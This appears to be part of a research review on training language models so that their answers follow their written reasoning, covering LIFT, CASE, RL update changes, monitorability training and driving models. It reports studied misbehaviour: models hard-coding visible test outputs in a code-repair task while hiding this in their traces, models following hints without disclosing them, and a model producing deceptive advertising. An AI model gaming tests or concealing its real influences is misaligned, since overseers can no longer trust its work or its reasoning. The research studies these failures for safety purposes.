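To test whether the gains carry over, researchers can compare how often models switch to the answer that an edited trace implies. Suppose that, for both images and videos, this share is 30% before training and 25% after training on answers alone. After training on traces, it is 45% for images and 30% for videos. Compared with answer-only training, the traces would then have raised dependence on the reasoning by 20 percentage points for images and 5 for videos. With 1,000 questions for each trained model in each medium, the standard error of the 15-point difference between those gains would be about 3 points. The researchers would also need to compare questions on which the models were equally confident before reasoning, since a model that is unsure of its direct answer is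 more likely to switch.

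## Can fine-tuning be changed so that answers rest on the reasoning?

Researchers can change fine-tuning so that a model's answers follow its written reasoning more closely, usually with little loss of accuracy. The evidence comes from fairly small models, and the clearest gains appear on tests that resemble the training. It is less clear that the models reason better or disclose more of what influenced them.

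Researchers have tried to make models' answers depend on their reasoning traces by changing the training examples, which tokens count in the loss, or how the question can influence the answer.

### Training on disrupted reasoning

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) build training examples from reasoning that has gone off course:

1. The model answers a question with a step-by-step trace.
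2. A program replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from a collection of about 350,000 facts and equations. It picks a fact from the same general area as the step but otherwise as unlike it as possible, and the model rewrites the fact in the style of the step.
3. The model continues from the irrelevant fact to a new answer.
4. The program scores the step by how much less likely the original answer has become.
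5. It keeps disrupted traces that score between 0.5 and 8. Below 0.5, the model has usually ignored or corrected the irrelevant fact. Above 8, the text is usually incoherent.
6. The model trains on the traces that remain, and those with higher scores count more.

For a question q, trace r and original answer a, the score of step i is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)}),$$

where r<sup>(i)</sup> is the disrupted trace. A score of 1 means that the original answer has become about 2.7 times less likely.

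The researchers compute the loss only on the text after the irrelevant fact, so the model doesn't learn to write such facts itself. To protect accuracy, they add the correct answer to the end of higher-scoring traces and give it its own weight in the loss.

They trained each of three models on examples from 1,000 questions and compared it with a copy trained on answers alone. They repeated the test used for scoring and also tried two edits not used in training. One replaces a step but keeps the later steps, and the other cuts the trace at that step. The table shows the average fall in the answer's log-probability, first for the answer-trained copy and then for the LIFT model.

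| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Step replaced, rest rewritten | Step replaced, rest kept | Trace cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 50% → 41% | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.10 → 1.63 | 3.95 → 5.32 |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 77% → 84% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 90% → 87% | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.43 → 0.75 | 3.47 → 4.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 87% → 91% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.35 |
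| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 90% → 90% | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.71 | 2.54 → 3.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | StrategyQA | 87% → 86% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.15 → 0.48 |

The answers depended more on the reasoning in every test, including the two new edits, and a third set of questions showed the same pattern. The largest relative gains were on StrategyQA, where dependence had been close to zero. With Qwen3-4B, for example, cutting the trace now lowers the original answer's probability to about 62% of its former value, compared with 86% for the answer-trained copy.

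All three sets of test questions come from datasets that also supplied training questions, so the gains hold for new edits but not necessarily for new kinds of question. The comparison with training on answers alone may also overstate LIFT's benefit, because such training can weaken dependence on the reasoning, as Lobo and colleagues found with Llama. LIFT was not compared with ordinary fine-tuning on traces.

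Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's 9-point drop on GSM8K exceeds their error margins. When they removed the correct answers from the training examples, Qwen3-8B's dependence score on GSM8K rose from 1.33 to 3.14 and its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%. This trade-off makes sense because, after a derailed trace, a model can often find the correct answer only by going back to the question. Training on that answer therefore protects accuracy but also strengthens the direct path from question to answer.

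### Altered traces with matching answers

In *CASE*, Wang and colleagues combine ordinary trace fine-tuning with three sets of altered examples:

- **Altered traces:** the question stays the same, but another model writes a different answer and a trace that leads to it.
- **Biased questions:** the question gains a sentence saying that an MIT professor believes a wrong answer, while the trace and answer stay the same.
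- **Empty questions:** the question disappears, but the trace, the answer and any multiple-choice options stay.

The loss covers both the trace and the answer for ordinary examples, but only the answer for examples with altered traces. The model therefore learns what answer should follow from a false trace without learning to write false traces.

The question about the train that leaves at 14:35 and travels for 2 hours 50 minutes shows how an altered trace penalises a model that reads only the question. The ordinary example calculates 35 + 50 = 85 and ends in 17:25. The altered example calculates 35 + 50 = 75 and ends in 17:15. A model that ignores the trace sees the same input twice, so it must give 17:25 the same probability p both times. Even if all the remaining probability goes to 17:15, its loss on the two answers is

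$$L = -\ln p - \ln(1-p).$$

For a model that ignores the trace, p = 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 on the ordinary example and 4.61 on the altered one. The lowest total loss such a model can reach is 1.39, at p = 0.5. A model that reads the trace can give the matching answer a probability of 0.99 each time, for a total loss of 0.02. Training therefore pushes the model to read the trace. But copying the time from the last line would work just as well, so training on the pair doesn't teach the model to use every step.

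After training, *CASE* also masks the question so that the model can't attend to it while writing its answer. The mask leaves multiple-choice options visible and hides only 80% of a true/false question. The model can still attend to its internal states from the trace, which it computed while attending to the question, so information about the question can reach the answer without appearing in the words of the trace.

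The researchers tested the training and the mask separately and together, on three models and four sets of questions. The table averages the published scores over the twelve pairs of model and question set. The last three columns show how often the answer changed after each edit.

| Method | Accuracy | Altered trace, same question | Altered question, same trace | Trace replaced with dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
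| Neither | 70% | 85% | 32% | 51% |
| Training only | 75% | 98% | 17% | 34% |
| Mask only | 69% | 89% | 17% | 68% |
| Training and mask | 75% | 93% | 13% | 72% |

Training alone made answers follow altered traces more often in all twelve combinations, and roughly halved the question's direct influence on answers. Yet when dots replaced the trace, the models kept their answers more often than before training. Training also made the models better at answering the questions, so they may need the trace less often but follow it more closely when it is there.

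The high score for dots with the mask is weak evidence of what the models learned. When the mask hides the question and dots replace the trace, a model sees little besides the answer options and can only guess. The test with altered traces has a different weakness, which is that the same model wrote the altered traces for both training and testing, using the same instructions.

*CASE* also did well on datasets outside its training. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was trained on one set of science questions and kept its gains on another. But Wang and colleagues report these results only with the mask on. The mask would hide the question on any dataset, so the results don't show how much of the learned behaviour carries over.

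Choosing better traces for ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to be enough to make answers rest on the reasoning. The same study tested an earlier method that fine-tunes models on traces meant to be faithful. On easy science questions, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that changed when dots replaced the trace fell from 54% to 2%, with almost no change in accuracy.

### Weakening the direct path during reinforcement learning

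Jia and colleagues leave the examples and rewards alone and change how RL updates the model. The model still sees the whole question when it writes its trace and answer. Only the calculation of the update differs, in one of four ways:

- **Update mask:** the answer can't attend to the question while the program calculates the update.
- **Gradient mask:** the calculation runs as usual, but no learning signal passes along the direct links from answer to question.
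- **CoT gradient:** only token positions within the trace contribute directly to the change in parameters.
- **FACT:** the program disturbs the model's internal representation of the question in the direction that does most harm, and trains the model to cope.

No mask remains in place after training, so any change in behaviour comes from what the model learned.

Gemma3-1B was trained on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess at the answer, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four changes to the training made it mention the guess more often, though a trace only had to contain the number to count as mentioning it. CoT gradient also gave much higher accuracy when the guess was wrong.

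The researchers then changed the guessed number either in the prompt or in the trace. They measured how far each edit moved the answer's probabilities, using the KL divergence, and combined the two:

$$D = \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{trace}} - \text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{trace}} + \text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

D is 1 if only the trace matters and −1 if only the prompt does. With ordinary RL, D became more negative during training. With CoT gradient and the two masks, it stayed near or above zero, while FACT gave less consistent results. This is direct evidence that answers can be made to depend more on the trace than they do with ordinary RL, but a value near zero means the prompt still matters about as much as the trace.

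In the code-repair task, the models soon learned to hard-code the expected outputs of the tests they could see. The 4-billion-parameter models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary RL or the gradient mask, the trace almost never showed the hard-coding. After the other three methods it often did, most reliably with CoT gradient, but the models kept doing it. A 12-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

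In the best test of whether the gains carry over, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. Models trained with CoT gradient and with ordinary RL followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without them. The model acknowledged the hints less and less over the course of ordinary RL, but explicit acknowledgement held steady with CoT gradient. The CoT-gradient rule doesn't require RL, but the researchers didn't test it in supervised fine-tuning.

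### Traces that tell a reader more

Some training aims to make models disclose in the trace what influenced their answers, rather than to make the answers depend on the trace. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect those influences from the trace. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve it in three ways. They used pairs of prompts that differed by an addition, such as new evidence, a suggested answer, or pressure to underperform or deceive.

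In the SFT method, a copy of the model receives private guidance to explain how the addition affects its decision. The model then trains on that copy's traces and answers without seeing the guidance. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own traces, and a frozen copy with the guidance supplies target probabilities for each token. The RL method gives 4 points if the answer shows the targeted behaviour and the trace openly attributes it to the addition. It subtracts 2 points if only one of these is true and gives 0 if neither is.

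Measuring monitorability is difficult because the model might have behaved the same way without the addition. Suppose the targeted behaviour occurs in a share p₁ of responses with the addition and p₀ without it. At least

$$R = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

of the cases with the addition must then be due to it. If the monitor detects an influence in a share T of those cases, its detection rate for behaviour that the addition really caused lies between

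$$\max\left(0,\frac{T+R-1}{R}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1,\frac{T}{R}\right).$$

If p₁ is 80%, p₀ is 20% and T is 60%, then R is 0.75 and the detection rate is between 47% and 80%. If the monitor also correctly detects no influence in 90% of responses without the targeted behaviour, multiplying each bound by that share gives monitorability scores of 42 and 72 out of 100.

The researchers tested every combination of three models, three training methods and three monitors. The upper score rose in all 27 cases and the lower one in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points. The largest came when RL raised Mistral Small's upper score from 45.8 to 76.3 with one of the monitors. The test questions came from a separate benchmark, so the gains extend beyond the training questions, though the additions were of the same broad kinds as in training. The three methods can't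 be ranked fairly because they differed in data, tuning and computing cost.

One test prompt asks how to advertise a VPN app that secretly collects user data, and warns that downloads may fall unless the advertising stresses privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive people for the sake of downloads, then advertised the app's privacy anyway. After training, it gave much the same deceptive answer, but in its trace it openly attributed the choice to the pressure for downloads. Fu and colleagues caution that higher scores don't establish that the traces are more faithful.

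### Training for shorter reasoning

Models often write steps that they don't use, and one possible remedy is to reward shorter traces. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning models on competition mathematics using three kinds of length pressure: a fixed limit, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same problem.

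They define faithfulness as how much a trace helps another model predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. If the predictor is right in a share a<sub>no</sub> of cases without the trace and a<sub>CoT</sub> with it, the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{CoT}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}.$$

An improvement from 70% to 79% counts as 30%, because it gains 9 of the 30 possible percentage points. Monitorability is the upper bound on the detection rate multiplied by the geometric mean of two shares: how often the monitor correctly detects no influence when the cue is added, and how often it does so without the cue.

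Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In Olmo3-7B, a target length shortened the traces by about 70% and lowered the faithfulness score from 38% to about 21%. But shortening the traces didn't always lower the score. The reward for relative brevity shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 30% to 33%.

Most of the loss came from models answering the same question differently across attempts. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost nobody else. After training with a medium target length, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for those patients, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for people with normal glucose. It still emphasized glucose in its traces, but the traces no longer predicted its answers well.

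Monitorability declined less. When a prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. When medical questions contained misleading cues, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but every model's score fell by more than 0.2 at the shortest target length. At that length, the monitor classified Qwen3-8B as having ignored the cue in 40% of the answers that matched the cue, compared with 6% before training.

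Neither measure tests whether a model's answers depend on its traces. A model could write a different trace on each attempt and follow it exactly every time. Its answers would then depend completely on its traces, but no single trace would predict them well.

### Reasoning in driving models

The main work beyond text is on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output movements for a robot or vehicle. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model that describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then plots a path.

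They first trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether each of five pairs is consistent: image and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. During RL, the driving model receives a reward for staying close to a human driver's path, plus the logarithm of the probability Pinocchio gives to each pair being consistent. If all five probabilities are 0.9, these logarithms add up to −0.53. If one drops to 0.1, the total is −2.72, so a single clear contradiction lowers the reward sharply.

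The researchers trained the model on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany.

| Training | Average path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| RL, path reward only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| RL, with a judge of the reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| RL, with Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio made the traces more consistent but slightly reduced driving accuracy. The gain in consistency also appeared in another country, but Google's Gemini model both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's scoring biases.

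The researchers also inserted hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded properly in both its trace and its path in 7.6% of them, compared with about 4.5% for the other models. That is roughly five scenes instead of three, a difference too small to show a reliable advantage.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can pass all five checks and still be a post-hoc rationale. A more direct test would be to replace "slow down" with "continue" in the trace while keeping the image fixed.

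### Obedience to bad reasoning

A model that learns to follow altered traces may simply be learning to follow bad reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues treat the validity of a trace and its faithfulness as separate goals, and higher dependence scores alone can't show that a model has achieved both.

*LIFT* gives the most reason for concern, because it discards most cases in which the model ignored or corrected the irrelevant fact. The model therefore trains on many examples of reasoning that stays off course and few in which it recovers. One question in the paper is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast dance music, at a funeral. The question includes the information that funerals are sombre and typically don't involve dancing. Before LIFT, replacing any step of Qwen3-4B's trace had no effect on the probability of the right answer. After LIFT, replacing a step made that answer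 about 20 times less likely, although the question still contained everything the model needed.

*CASE* directly rewards wrong answers after wrong traces. Its good accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't show that this is safe, because a model whose own traces are mostly sound can follow them without making many more mistakes. The risk would appear when a trace contains an error or when someone else supplies part of it.

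*CASE* and *LIFT* do not necessarily make a model more likely to disclose a hint's influence, and neither study measured this. When *CASE* trains on a biased question, it supplies a trace unaffected by the hint and teaches the model to keep that trace's answer. This may stop the hint from changing the answer directly, but the hint can still shape the reasoning without being mentioned, as happened in the experiments by Macar and colleagues. If the answer then follows the reasoning more closely, the hint could have more influence.

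In the mathematics experiment by Jia and colleagues, CoT gradient kept the influence of unseen hints more visible without making the model follow them more often. This is the best evidence that more disclosure need not mean more obedience. However, that model had not trained on altered traces, so the result doesn't answer the objection to *CASE* and *LIFT*. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The RL reward in *Learning to Be Monitored* gives 4 points for openly explained deception and none for an honest answer that the pressure didn't affect.

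A direct test could give a model the same faulty line, "35 + 50 = 75", before and after training on altered traces. The model would have to answer immediately in one condition and could keep reasoning in the other. A model that uses its trace well might answer 17:15 in the first condition, but should correct the sum and answer 17:25 in the second. A model that follows its trace without checking it would answer 17:15 both times. Adding a new kind of hint to the question would show whether the training had also changed what the model discloses.
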